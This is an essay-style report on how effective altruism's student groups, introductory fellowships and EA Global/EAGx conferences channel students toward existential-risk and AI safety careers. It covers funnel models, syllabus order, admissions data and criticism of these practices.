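# Effective altruism conferences and university groups as recruitment for existential-risk careers

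## How student groups, courses and conferences became a recruitment funnel

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It starts from the claim that some attempts to do good achieve far more than others. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is right, a person should compare problems before choosing one to work on. Effective altruists call this comparison cause prioritisation.

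An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports many of its student groups, made a longtermist case for reducing existential risk in *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018). It argued that far more people may live in the future than live now and that their lives matter morally, so most of the value our actions can affect is in the future. Extinction would destroy all of that value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. CEA thought AI was probably the most significant of the known existential risks. It also granted that the argument rests on significant moral and empirical assumptions, and that global health and animal welfare remained important. The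 appeal to a student who wants to do good is fairly plain, because the problem is enormous and few people work on it.

### The path from campus to career

A typical student first hears about EA at a freshers' fair or a campus talk, then joins an introductory fellowship, a discussion course of about six to eight weeks that other students usually run. An organiser invites the keener participants for coffee. CEA's *A Model of an EA Group* advised organisers to use this half-hour or hour to be friendly, suggest reading and perhaps hand over a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, the 2015 introduction to EA by the philosopher William MacAskill, rather than to teach a lesson. Over a later coffee, the organiser and a committed member discuss career plans, and the free book might be *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

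Retreats come next, with more intense socialising and more teaching, followed by conferences. Local organisers run EAGx conferences for their regions, and CEA runs EA Global for people already acting on the ideas. The last stages are research fellowships (a few months of supervised work, usually paid) and jobs.

Not everyone needs every step, and most people leave partway through. CEA called this "leakage" and accepted it as a consequence of setting priorities. It preferred getting a few people all the way through to moving everyone one stage further. An organiser could work out a detailed career plan with a committed member in the time it takes to convince one newcomer that EA might be reasonable.

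### From pledges to careers

The early student groups had a different purpose, and the path above took about a decade to form.

- Around 2010, students set up groups mainly to promote giving. Many were chapters of Giving What We Can, an organisation that began in Oxford in 2009 and whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities.
- In 2015 the movement held its first conferences under the name EA Global.
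- In early 2018 CEA took applications for Community Building Grants, which pay people to organise groups. It received over 30, most of them for full-time work, as it reported in *CEA update, April 2018* (2018).
- In 2021 and 2022 groups, paid organisers and conferences multiplied, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy and from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
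- In November 2022 FTX collapsed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy a year later. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, described how suspicion spread to CEA, Giving What We Can and MacAskill, who had advised the young Bankman-Fried.
- In 2023 and 2024 engagement with CEA's programmes fell moderately. During 2024 CEA deliberately put growth aside to rebuild its foundations.
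- In 2025 CEA made its first concerted effort to grow since FTX, and engagement rose by 20–25%, according to *CEA is growing again*.

The turn from giving to careers had a financial cause. In November 2015 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice based on EA principles, argued that the movement lacked talented people more than money. CEA agreed, and attributed the change largely to Open Philanthropy, which was granting hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With so much money available, a student who changed career looked more valuable than one who pledged a tenth of a graduate salary.

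### The funnel and the three factors

CEA announced its models of community building in *CEA update, May 2018* (2018). The best known, *The Funnel Model*, borrows from marketing the idea that many people have some interest in a product, some read about it, fewer buy it, and fewer still buy it again. CEA applied this to engagement with EA, but noted that it was not selling anything and that community members, unlike customers, influence one another. The levels of engagement come from *The Concentric Circles model*.

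| Level | Who is in it | What CEA used to move people to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who might like EA but have not met it | Newsletter, local groups |
| Followers | People who have spent a couple of hours on the ideas and find them plausible, but do not act | Local groups, Giving What We Can, EAGx, online content |
| Participants | People who have spent a couple of days and want to act | EA Global, CEA internships |
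| Contributors | People who have spent weeks or months and will make significant sacrifices | Grants, individual events and coaching |
| Core | People who have given their career, or most of their resources, to EA | No direct effort, though CEA ran some events for leaders |
| Leadership | Heads of major EA organisations and leading thinkers | |

CEA's *Models of Community Building* explains that the funnel was a plan for moving people inward through the circles, which only describe the community. In 2018, CEA concentrated on moving contributors into the core.

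In the table, CEA listed attending EAGx both as a way of turning followers into participants and as a sign that someone is a participant. It did the same with EA Global at the next level of involvement. Attendance counts alone therefore cannot show that a conference made anyone more involved.

Engagement is also a different thing from doing good. CEA's own example was Bill Gates, who has probably had more impact than nearly everyone in EA and yet sits outside its core. A separate three-factor model dealt with impact, which CEA treated as a product in the mathematical sense:

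impact = resources × dedication × realization

Resources are the money, useful labour, skills and connections a person has. Dedication is the proportion of those resources that goes to helping others, and realization is how efficiently the person uses that proportion. Because the factors multiply, a talented and devoted person who works on something useless achieves nothing. Dedication cannot exceed 100%, so someone who already devotes a tenth of their resources can increase it at most tenfold. Resources have no such limit. CEA thought people differed most in resources, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but that dedication and realization were easier to influence.

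Together, the models suggest a method in which organisers look for people who have unusual resources, or may gain them, and then try to increase their dedication and influence their choice of problem. CEA saw that this conflicted with its wish for a diverse and welcoming community. The link between the models is also weak, since CEA wrote only that engagement is "probably correlated" with realization and offered no data. If the correlation is low, an organiser could fill the inner circles without doing much good.

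### Harvard's plan for 2018–19

Cullen O'Keefe, president of the student group covering every Harvard school except the undergraduate college, turned these models into a plan for the group in *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*. The plan started from the shortage of talent. EA organisations had told 80,000 Hours that they would want $250,000 to give up their most recent junior hire for three years. O'Keefe concluded that most of the group's value would come from "Core EAs", roughly people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when choosing a career. Later organisers speak of highly engaged members, meaning people whose careers or giving reflect EA ideas. Under the plan, organisers were to ask how each activity would move people further down the funnel.

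At the top of the funnel, O'Keefe wanted to replace full introductions to EA with a "taste" of it. The plan targeted people already inclined to do good and students in fields that had produced Core EAs before, such as philosophy, computer science, economics and biology. Next came one-to-one meetings, which built friendships, conveyed the ideas accurately and lightly tested reliability, since students had to be willing to sign up. Those who stayed were offered career planning, personal introductions and many social events. O'Keefe thought that helping people feel at home in EA and identify strongly with it was one of the best ways to keep them. Pledge drives, once the main activity of such groups, became a minor one.

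Holly Elmore, commenting on the drafts, objected that this "seems to make EA into a secret society". She thought the Harvard groups had been strongest when they did a lot in public, and asked whether the group was now just a feeder for EA organisations. O'Keefe largely agreed about the value of public work but ranked it below developing Core EAs, and replied that a Core EA need not follow the careers that 80,000 Hours favoured. All this is good evidence of what a well-read organiser meant to do, but it doesn't show how many students moved through the funnel. O'Keefe admitted having no solid model of the final stage.

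### Why universities

Students have not yet committed to a career, so they can change their plans easily. Selective universities also bring together people likely to have a lot of the first factor, resources. O'Keefe listed what made Harvard students promising: flexible careers, political and social capital, excellent academic resources, high expected earnings and sympathetic attitudes.

CEA still argues for outreach at universities. Its 2025 call for student organisers cited an estimate by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that only 3–7% of university students have heard of EA, which suggests plenty of room to grow. It also cited an Open Philanthropy survey in which most of 217 people with promising careers first encountered EA ideas at about college age.

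In a 2020 discussion within the movement, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested a less flattering reason, that younger people might be easier to convert because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting (quoted in Gleiberman, 2023, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*). If Shlegeris was right, campus recruiting is efficient partly because students are worse judges of the recruiter. As O'Keefe noted, students are also of little immediate use to the movement. Any benefit comes years later, after many other things have influenced them.

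### Who runs it and who pays

Students still run most campus groups. CEA's Organiser Support Programme gives them mentors, workshops and help with funding, and CEA refers students who want a group on AI alone to Kairos, which has its own support programme. CEA also runs online courses, and its events team runs EA Global. Local organisers run EAGx and the one-day EA Summits, which are meant for newcomers, with support from CEA. Students can ask for free EA Global tickets, so donors pay much of the cost. Separate research organisations offer most of the fellowships and jobs that these programmes lead to.

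Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, pays for much of this work with the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Giving What We Can explained in *Community building for effective altruism* that Open Philanthropy was so dominant that another donor's gift to this work often just reduced what it put in. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's leaders named overdependence on a single funder as a risk. Partly to broaden its funding base, CEA merged in July 2025 with EA Funds, which raises and distributes money from other donors.

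### A designed funnel or an open inquiry

One reading of this history is that people who wanted more workers on existential risk used global poverty to attract them. Gleiberman, who observed EA's online spaces for four years and analyzed 4,836 public documents, argues something close to this. In this account, a phrase like "doing good" meant malaria nets to newcomers and AI safety to insiders, and the shared vocabulary moved recruits from one cause to the other. MacAskill had written in 2012 that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. The Harvard plan also fits this reading, because O'Keefe wanted the group to mirror CEA's focus on the long-term future but put less emphasis on longtermism in early outreach. The plan kept some pledge work partly because a number of Core EAs, including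 O'Keefe, had come in that way.

Alternatively, EA may ask an open question, and many people who pursue it may end up focusing on existential risk. CEA wrote that it did not want a community "exclusively or perpetually focused" on the problems it then ranked highest, since it might be wrong about them. O'Keefe's stated worry was that introductory events became shallow and overwhelming when they covered everything, a common concern among teachers. Gleiberman quotes a forum user who took several years to accept longtermism and never felt duped.

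Gleiberman's documents show that newcomers were often introduced to global poverty first, and that leaders knew which causes many of them would move on to. The charge of concealment is harder to support, because CEA published its preference for the long-term future on its own website. Gleiberman also chose not to interview members, so the study has no interview evidence of what students understood at the time. Philosophers call a moral theory esoteric if following it means not teaching it openly to everyone. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) suggests that EA is "partly esoteric" because people who aim to do the most good have to think indirectly, using that aim to choose more immediate goals.

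Some of the doubt comes from inside the movement. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* complains that EA has become less interested in a genuinely open question and more interested in getting people to follow established paths. *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* calls the strategy behind such paths "cause-first", meaning that community builders mainly try to get more people into the top causes.

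One fair way to test the two readings is to look at what organisers count as success. In *A Model of an EA Group*, CEA proposed counting the members who were in, or intended to enter, high-impact careers on "priority paths". It reasoned that such a career showed both dedication and a sophisticated understanding of how to improve the world. A student who carefully weighed the arguments and rejected the list of paths would add nothing to that count. CEA acknowledged that the measure missed some kinds of value. It also warned that optimising for a measure can weaken its connection with success (Goodhart's law), and gave the example of a group that hands out lots of books to people who don't want them.

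## The introductory fellowship and its path from charity to existential risk

An introductory fellowship is easy to join. In fall 2025, the application form from Columbia University's student group, Columbia EA (2025), took about six minutes. Applicants described a conversation that had changed their mind about something important, said what they hoped to get out of the course, and listed two questions that interested them. One example on the form was "Do shrimp deserve moral consideration?" Those accepted were placed in sections of three to five students with one or two facilitators. Sections met for an hour on eight Wednesday evenings, with a two-week break in the middle for midterms and EA Global in New York. Students could stay for a free dinner.

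Other groups mostly keep the same format but change the length. UChicago EA's *Introductory Fellowship* lasts six weeks and makes students eligible for a regional "next steps" retreat. EA UW, the group at Wisconsin–Madison, offers a seven-week version in its *Introductory Programs* and directs students to AI safety courses run by other student organisations. CEA's free online course, *Intro to effective altruism*, lasts eight weeks, and each week includes two hours of preparation and a 90-minute discussion in groups of four to eight.

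The person leading the discussion may know only slightly more about EA than the students. When Yale's group expanded its course around the start of 2021, some of its six facilitators knew EA only from taking the fellowship the semester before.

### The syllabus, week by week

The usual reading list is the *EA Handbook*, which CEA has suggested to student groups and used for its own online courses. In *About this handbook*, Dalton (2022), of CEA, estimated that the readings and exercises take students two to two and a half hours a week. Dalton also told students that talk about ideas is often recreational, and that they should sometimes ask how an idea, if true, would affect their career plans.

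The readings for *1. The effectiveness mindset* introduce scope sensitivity, the idea that saving ten lives matters more than saving one and saving a billion matters far more than saving ten. They also cover tradeoffs and the "scout mindset" of seeking the truth rather than defending one's existing views. One short essay lists four ideas that the reader supposedly already holds: it is important to help others, people are equal, helping more is better than helping less, and our resources are limited. A commenter on the handbook pointed out that someone can hold all four and still have other beliefs that override them, such as a special obligation to a particular group. All the later weeks rely on the idea that helping more is better, so a student who accepts it only with exceptions should apply those exceptions there too.

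The second week is about global poverty and how widely charities differ in what they achieve. Students learn Fermi estimation, a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities. In the exercise set by EA NUS, the group at the National University of Singapore, they estimate their lifetime income and work out what a tenth of it would achieve at each of three charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Then they have $1,000 to give and may pick only one charity. In later weeks, students also compare outcomes in numbers, but with much weaker data.

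In the third week, students discuss whether to care about animal suffering. The topic is partly a lesson in impartiality, which *What could the future hold?* (Dalton, 2022) defines as discounting others for their location, time or species only if those things are morally relevant. A student who has just stopped discounting others by species will find it natural to stop discounting them by when they are born two weeks later.

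Existential risk arrives in *4. Our final century?*, with a chapter of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and readings on pandemics worse than COVID-19. The week relies on expected value:

expected value = probability of an outcome × value of that outcome

Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a project reduces its chance by one in a million. The project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly make no difference. To accept this reasoning, a student has to be willing to act on small probabilities that no trial can measure. This seems to be the largest step in the course, and a student who was persuaded in the second week by the good evidence behind the charities has a reason not to take it.

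Longtermism follows in *5. What could the future hold?*. To agree with it, students have to accept that future people count as much as present ones, which extends the lesson of the third week, and that we can predictably influence the far future. The handbook presents longtermism as something that can "bolster" the case for reducing extinction risk. That case doesn't strictly require longtermism, since a catastrophe that kills everyone alive is bad enough even without counting future people.

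The readings for the sixth week, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, cover expert forecasts, the case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity, strategies for reducing the danger, and "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Students need the idea of existential risk from the fourth week. Longtermism, the subject of the fifth week, raises the stakes further, but a student who thinks advanced AI could kill people now living can skip that week and still reach the same career.

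In the last two weeks, participants are meant to form their own views and plan what to do next, but local groups adapt these weeks. The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024) describes a final meeting in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, at which an undergraduate leader and four fellows discussed critiques of EA.

### How much of the course is about existential risk

The first edition of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook* dates from when student groups mainly promoted giving. It opened with Peter Singer's essay on the drowning child, then covered charity evaluation and career choice, where a chapter by MacAskill recommended working on Wall Street rather than for a charity. The second edition, in 2018, gave much more space to AI, which by one critic's count took up almost 46% of the pages about particular causes. The next two editions had eight parts each,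 and the first six parts of each compare as follows.

| Part | Third edition | Fourth edition (2022), with current titles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The effectiveness mindset | The effectiveness mindset |
| 2 | Differences in impact | Differences in impact |
| 3 | Expanding our compassion | Radical empathy |
| 4 | Longtermism | Our final century? |
| 5 | Existential risk | What could the future hold? And why care? |
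| 6 | Emerging technologies | Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) |

The share is three of eight weeks in both editions, but the order changed. In the third edition, *Part 4* introduced longtermism with the criticism that most cost-effectiveness analyses leave out long-term effects, and *Part 5* then applied it to existential risk. The fourth edition puts existential risk first, so students can consider it before they have a view on longtermism.

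The Centre for Effective Altruism very roughly estimated that the fourth edition was 50% core principles, 30% longtermism and existential risk, 10% animal welfare and 10% global health. Longtermism and existential risk therefore made up about 60% of the material on causes.

AI now takes up more of that share. An earlier version of the sixth week, *6. Smarter than us*, combined AI with readings on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The current reading list omits the readings on Bayes' rule.

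Campus versions from 2025 mostly keep to this plan or shorten it. The late-2025 syllabus from EA NUS has eight sessions and repeats much of CEA's introduction word for word. Its first two sessions require nothing on existential risk, though the optional list for the first includes a talk by Nick Bostrom. NYU EA has a six-week course and lists AI safety alongside global health, animal welfare and climate change. CEA's advertising gives AI less prominence than its syllabus does. In autumn 2026, the web page for the online course listed five questions for students to explore, including ones about the next pandemic and how climate change compares with other risks, but none mentioned AI.

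### From Harvard to summer courses on Zoom

Harvard's undergraduate group had a fellowship by about 2012. By spring 2018 it was disorganised, so that summer the group appointed someone to run it, rewrote the materials and renamed it Arete, a Greek word for excellence. The new course lasted nine weeks. Each week fellows read for about an hour, filled in a short form and talked for an hour over dinner. The course also included social events, one-to-one meetings, a game about giving away money and a blog post assignment.

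Harvard gave away the materials and a handover guide. Within a year, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford and several other universities were using them, and at least seven more planned to start. Columbia and Harvard still use the name. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, one of the course's organisers guessed that Harvard had around 40 fellows in fall 2022.

The pandemic moved the format online. In summer 2020 Yale ran a joint course over Zoom with new groups at McGill and Northeastern, partly to train organisers who could start their own courses that autumn. A few months later CEA was trying out its online programme.

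The most recent counts of graduates from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) are below. The growth rates are recalculated from these counts because two of CEA's published percentages are wrong.

| Graduates | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA's online courses | 561 | 769 | 37% | 37% |
| Fellowships at groups in the main support programme | about 650 | about 700 | about 8% | 9% |
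| Fellowships at pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 108% | 209% |
| Total | about 1,324 | about 1,704 | about 29% | not given |

The 9% figure is a small error on rounded numbers. The 209% figure is a real mistake, because 235 is about 208% *of* 113, so the number of graduates roughly doubled rather than tripled. Online courses account for over half of the total increase. Some of that growth may be unrelated to the introductory course, since CEA also launched a four-day online career bootcamp in 2025.

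Student groups have since returned to the summer format. Bluhm (2026), in *College students*, urged every university group to run a virtual course for incoming freshmen. Yale's group did so in 2025 and began the academic year with regular attendance at weekly meetings and a few summer participants on its board. For summer 2026, Princeton's group received over 130 sign-ups and had 10 facilitators running 14 cohorts, while groups at Harvard, Brown and MIT were testing the same model. Alumni and professionals can lead the discussions, so even a campus with no active group can hold a course.

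Bluhm said openly that incoming freshmen are attractive recruits because they want to make friends and have no ties to other clubs, which gives an EA group "first mover's advantage". That is a good reason to expect high attendance, but it also calls for some care, because these students hear the arguments before they have met most of the people on campus who might disagree with them.

### What the course does to participants

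Completion rates are often high, but they depend heavily on whom a group admits. At Harvard, 43 of 45 fellows finished in 2018–19, and about half stayed involved in the club. At the University of Florida, 13 students came to the first meeting of a redesigned course in fall 2022, and 8 earned certificates. The following spring, 17 came and 15 earned certificates. Of the 52 people who applied across the two semesters, 23 finished.

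The best results come from Yale's joint course in summer 2020. All 15 fellows completed it, average attendance was 95%, and 87% gave it at least 9 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it to a friend. Ten of the 12 fellows counted from Northeastern, McGill and Yale later joined their groups' boards. In a normal semester, Yale expected two or three new board members, according to the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*.

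The 16 fellows were chosen from 80 applicants, at a time when many internships had fallen through. The organisers selected for altruism, open-mindedness and "potential receptiveness", which they judged partly by whether an applicant's career ideas seemed compatible with EA's priority paths. In the interviews and throughout the course, they brought up the idea of running a group. Because the fellows were so heavily selected and encouraged, the number who joined a board is weak evidence of the readings' effect.

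The organisers also surveyed fellows before and after. The only statistically significant change was that more fellows strongly agreed that more people should work on biosecurity. This is weak evidence that the fellowship persuaded them. The survey asked 15 respondents many questions, so one significant result could easily be luck, and students in the summer of 2020 already had reason to worry about pandemics without the fellowship's readings.

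McCurdy and Woodside, two organisers of Yale's group, then tested its selection process. They ranked fellows from four cohorts in 2019 and 2020 by interview score, and again by later engagement, on a scale that ran from dropping out to becoming president of the group. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The four results were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, none of them significant.

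Commenters objected that the analysis covered only people whom Yale had admitted. Among professional basketball players, for example, height barely predicts salary, but teams are still right to pick tall people. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in both spring semesters they had interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them, so the scores still varied considerably. However, each cohort had only about 15 fellows, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, and a moderately useful interview would not produce one that high. The results show only that Yale had no evidence its interviews worked, but that was reason enough to stop relying on them.

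Yale's EA group decided to accept every fellowship applicant who completed the form, came to the interview, committed the time and didn't say anything that seemed directly opposed to EA. The last condition still keeps out some of the students most likely to argue.

Organisers at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise and came closer to measuring a counterfactual effect, because they also tracked the applicants they rejected. Admitted students were 35% more likely to engage with the group. The difference disappeared once the organisers controlled for application scores, which suggests that they had admitted people who would have engaged anyway. The study was small and ended with the course, so it could not detect later career changes. Unexpectedly, students who scored higher for open-mindedness engaged less, though this may be due to chance or a poor measure of open-mindedness.

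### Whether the order of topics favours an answer

CEA gave three reasons for its 50/30/10/10 split. First, some causes are harder to explain than others, and explaining AI takes more pages than explaining bednets. Second, the handbook should roughly represent the views of people who have been involved in EA for a long time, and CEA's rough impression was that they would give over 60% of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes. Third, no cause should dominate so much that students could "read the room" and work out what they were meant to believe. CEA admitted that its split still risked this.

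The second reason is the weakest, because it is partly circular. Long-standing members stayed after earlier introductions, some of which leaned heavily toward AI. People who found the arguments unconvincing were presumably more likely to leave, so their views count for little when CEA decides what the next students should read.

To offset the tilt, CEA added criticism of each cause and devoted the seventh week to students' own doubts. The criticism is uneven in quality. In the fifth week, the case against longtermism comes largely from a personal essay, "Why I am probably not a longtermist". Its author commented that they were "a bit appalled" if this was the best the movement could offer newcomers. A member of the handbook team mostly agreed and said they had asked around for something stronger. Another commenter thought the global health week left students far too confident about charity,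 and suggested having them read two trials of vaccine distribution in southern India and predict the results of a third in the north.

There is a decent case for the existing order, since the later arguments use ideas from the earlier weeks and it makes sense to teach expected value before applying it to extinction. One organiser defended the existential-risk weeks as honest, because newcomers will see AI jobs on EA job boards and wonder why nobody mentioned them. Yale's facilitators told fellows that they aimed to present unfamiliar arguments, not to convince them. But an organiser who had come from vegan advocacy recalled a first course with only one week on longtermism, and thought that three would have scared them off. A president of Columbia's group went further and satirised the syllabus.

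The syllabus and CEA's strategy are both public, so nobody is hiding the later weeks. The balance of the readings is harder to defend, because the syllabus assigns a book chapter by longtermism's strongest advocates but only a blog post by its critics.

Organisers who redesigned the course were mostly trying to solve other problems. Florida's group cut the weekly preparation to about 20 minutes and added professional skills such as project management, partly because its founder thought longtermism and AI had little mass appeal. Its course covered longtermism, existential risk and emerging technology in two weeks instead of three, with no separate week on AI. *Running a Project-Based Intro Fellowship* describes a London campus where organisers added a project and spent more time getting to know the fellows. Fewer people dropped out and engagement rose, but it is hard to know which change helped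 because organisers made both at once.

A common complaint is that participants don't do the readings. Harvard EA now sets aside about half of each two-hour meeting for reading. An April Fools' post, *We’re revamping the Intro Fellowship!* (Jemima, 2025), proposed removing the readings and replacing the course with a very long group hike.

*We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* argues for a more immersive format, so that interested students can move through the funnel as fast as they like. That would leave them even less time to reconsider each argument before hearing the next. A group that wanted to know whether the order of topics affects students' priorities could give half its cohorts the existential-risk weeks before the poverty and animal weeks, then compare how the two halves rank the causes at the end.

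## EA Global and EAGx conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism encourages the student groups it mentors to send committed members to its conferences. It suggests that groups hold events where members fill in their applications together, and its mentors present a conference as a valuable next step. At a conference, a student who has just read about AI risk or malaria nets in a fellowship can meet people who work on them.

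### From Leverage's summits to EA Global

The conferences began outside CEA in 2013, when Leverage Research, a research group in the San Francisco Bay Area, held a seven-day event called the EA Summit. Staff came from GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Peter Singer and the existential-risk funder Jaan Tallinn gave keynotes. People working on poverty and people working on AI therefore met at these events from the start.

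According to *Mistakes we've made*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's public list of its errors, Leverage passed the series to CEA in 2015, and CEA expanded it into EA Global. Leverage helped with its first few years and lent CEA work space, and a few people worked for both organisations. Leverage also supplied the location and much of the content for the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 CEA programme for promising students. Some fellows had not expected Leverage to be so involved, and some applicants said the interviews made them deeply uncomfortable. CEA's staff disagreed about working with Leverage, and the two organisations have not worked together since 2018.

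The first three EA Globals took place within one month in 2015, in California, Oxford and Melbourne. In a comment on *10 years of EA Global* (2025), one person who attended the Melbourne event remembered the catering as carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus.

In 2016 CEA publicly committed to a large event and then struggled to sell tickets. Its staff invented deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who had not checked the text, which CEA now considers dishonest. In 2017 it made the London event more selective halfway through admissions, so people it had pressed to attend in 2016 could be turned away.

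EAGx began on 30 April 2016 with simultaneous events in Boston and Berkeley. The "x" is borrowed from TEDx, the local version of TED talks. In 2024 CEA revived the name "EA Summit" for its one-day events, which are not connected to Leverage. It first tried these events in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa.

### Three formats

The table's cost figures for EAGx events and Summits cover 2024 and 2025 and come from Malone, who coordinates EAGx events for CEA. The attendance figures count each person once per year within each format.

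| | EA Global | EAGx | EA Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | CEA | Local team, with CEA's money and regular support | Local team, with less of CEA's time |
| Audience | People who know EA well and act on it, or plan to | People who know the core ideas, mostly from the region | Mostly newcomers |
| Length | 2–3 days | 2–3 days | 1 day |
| Cost of one event | Under $1.5 million (2024) | $70,000–280,000 | $10,000–30,000 |
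| Events in 2025 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| People in 2024 | 2,294 | 2,866 | 409 |
| People in 2025 | 2,943 | 3,238 | 1,095 |
| Growth | 28% | 13% | 168% |

CEA reported EAGx growth as 20%, but its own counts give 13%, and those counts include a student summit in London that was not strictly an EAGx. CEA attributed much of EA Global's growth to moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. The growth therefore shows that more people would come if asked, but is weaker evidence that more people had become committed.

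The Summits added more people than either of the larger formats. They averaged about 120 people each, which puts the cost at very roughly $80 to $250 per person. A Summit takes its organisers 150 to 400 hours, while an EAGx team of four to six people may spend 1,500. CEA planned at least 22 Summits and 10 EAGx events for 2026. The EAGx events vary in size. *EAGxSingapore 2026* had room for 250 people from Southeast and East Asia, and James Herbert, who led the team for EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, reported 517 attendees.

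The largest EA Global so far took place in London in June 2025 and drew 1,596 people, 12% more than the year before (Harling, 2025, *A reflection on EA Global London*).

### What happens over a weekend

Applicants fill in a short form about their work or plans. According to *EA Global 2026* (IvanB, 2025), one approval would cover all three of the year's events, planned for San Francisco in February, London in May and the US East Coast in the autumn. CEA gives some travel money to people who could not otherwise attend. In earlier years attendees used 70–75% of the support it approved, but for London in 2025 they used about 98%. Student groups also look for money elsewhere. In *EA Cam goes to San Fran*, EA Cambridge told members to apply to the university for help with flights of about £600.

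A week or two before the conference, attendees get access to Swapcard, an app where they write a profile, list the help they want and can offer, and request meetings with others at a set time and place. These one-on-one meetings are the main purpose of the event, since attendees consistently rate them above the talks. When CEA cut a stage from its Boston conference in 2024, only a couple of people complained that there were too few sessions. Employers also look for recruits at an organisation fair, and many senior people come mainly to give advice.

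First-time attendees with few meetings can volunteer. They train for two and a half hours beforehand, work one shift of four to six hours each day, and otherwise take part like everyone else.

Robert Harling, who now runs EA Global, started by going to the 2019 London conference with a large contingent from EA Warwick, a student group, and volunteering on logistics. Harling recalls in *10 years of EA Global* feeling anxious that weekend and spending most of it with friends. At a virtual conference during the pandemic, Harling booked eleven one-on-ones. By the San Francisco conference in 2022, people were asking Harling for meetings. By the London conference in 2023, Harling was working full-time for EA Cambridge, and spent the event looking for people to hire and supporting the Cambridge members attending.

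Frances Lorenz's first conference, London in 2021, went more as CEA intends. Lorenz flew in from Canada without knowing what to do, but had often been told to book meetings and messaged many people. Sawyer Bernath, who then ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, offered advice unprompted after seeing that Lorenz was trying to build a community around AI safety.

CEA collected both stories from its own staff for an anniversary, so it would not have asked a student who stayed with friends in 2019 and never attended another conference.

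### How much of it is about AI

CEA's attendance counts do not separate people by cause. The best evidence comes from its February 2024 Bay Area conference, which it devoted to global catastrophic risks. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) put attendance at 820. Of the 184 survey respondents, 37% found it more valuable than a normal EA Global, 34% about the same and 9% less valuable, while the rest had nothing to compare it with. Some complained that AI had crowded out the other risks.

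About 90% of respondents also thought they would probably have come without the theme. In *EAG Bay Area*, Harling (2025) gave this as one reason for dropping the theme the next year. The other was CEA's "principles-first" policy of promoting EA's way of thinking rather than particular causes. The survey suggests that ordinary Bay Area conferences already appealed to people concerned with catastrophic risks, although it can't show how many people focused on other causes stayed away.

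CEA's published success stories give another rough indication. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024) lists fourteen from that year's EA Global and EAGx events, seven of them about AI. Excluding the themed conference, four of eleven are about AI. CEA chose the stories as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample. At the 2025 London conference, more than 400 people attended the closing session, where William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed EA's relationship to AI safety.

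CEA runs a smaller event, the Summit on Existential Security, for people already working on existential risk. Attendance grew from 168 in 2023 to 213 in 2024. CEA has also looked into holding an AI safety conference without the EA name.

The conferences help other causes too. CEA admits neglecting animal advocacy in 2015 and 2016 and has since taken advice from specialists. In 2022, a panel on aquatic animals in London led to a podcast interview with the Shrimp Welfare Project, which then began to get much more attention. At EAGxAmsterdam, 26 people pledged to give 10% of their income and 31 took a trial pledge.

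### The dispute over admissions

In *Open EA Global* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed that CEA let in anyone who wanted to come. The last EA Global had drawn 1,500 people, while 13,000 had gone to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, so CEA was evidently keeping its event small by choice. Alexander gave several reasons to think this was a mistake:

- Rejection makes dedicated people angry or miserable. One person had volunteered for several years before hearing that they were not impressive enough to attend.
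- Nobody can reliably spot promising people. In their early twenties, Alexander was teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year and the journalist Kelsey Piper was babysitting in return for a room.
- Selecting people who fit the current idea of "promising" shuts out new ideas. The conversation Alexander remembered best from the 2017 conference was with a recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink.
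- Scrupulous people don't apply, because they fear taking a place from someone who needs it more. Alexander had stopped applying, and when the subject came up in a group of five, two others had too.

As a compromise, Alexander suggested opening the talks to everyone and restricting only the networking app, or holding a separate selective conference for each cause.

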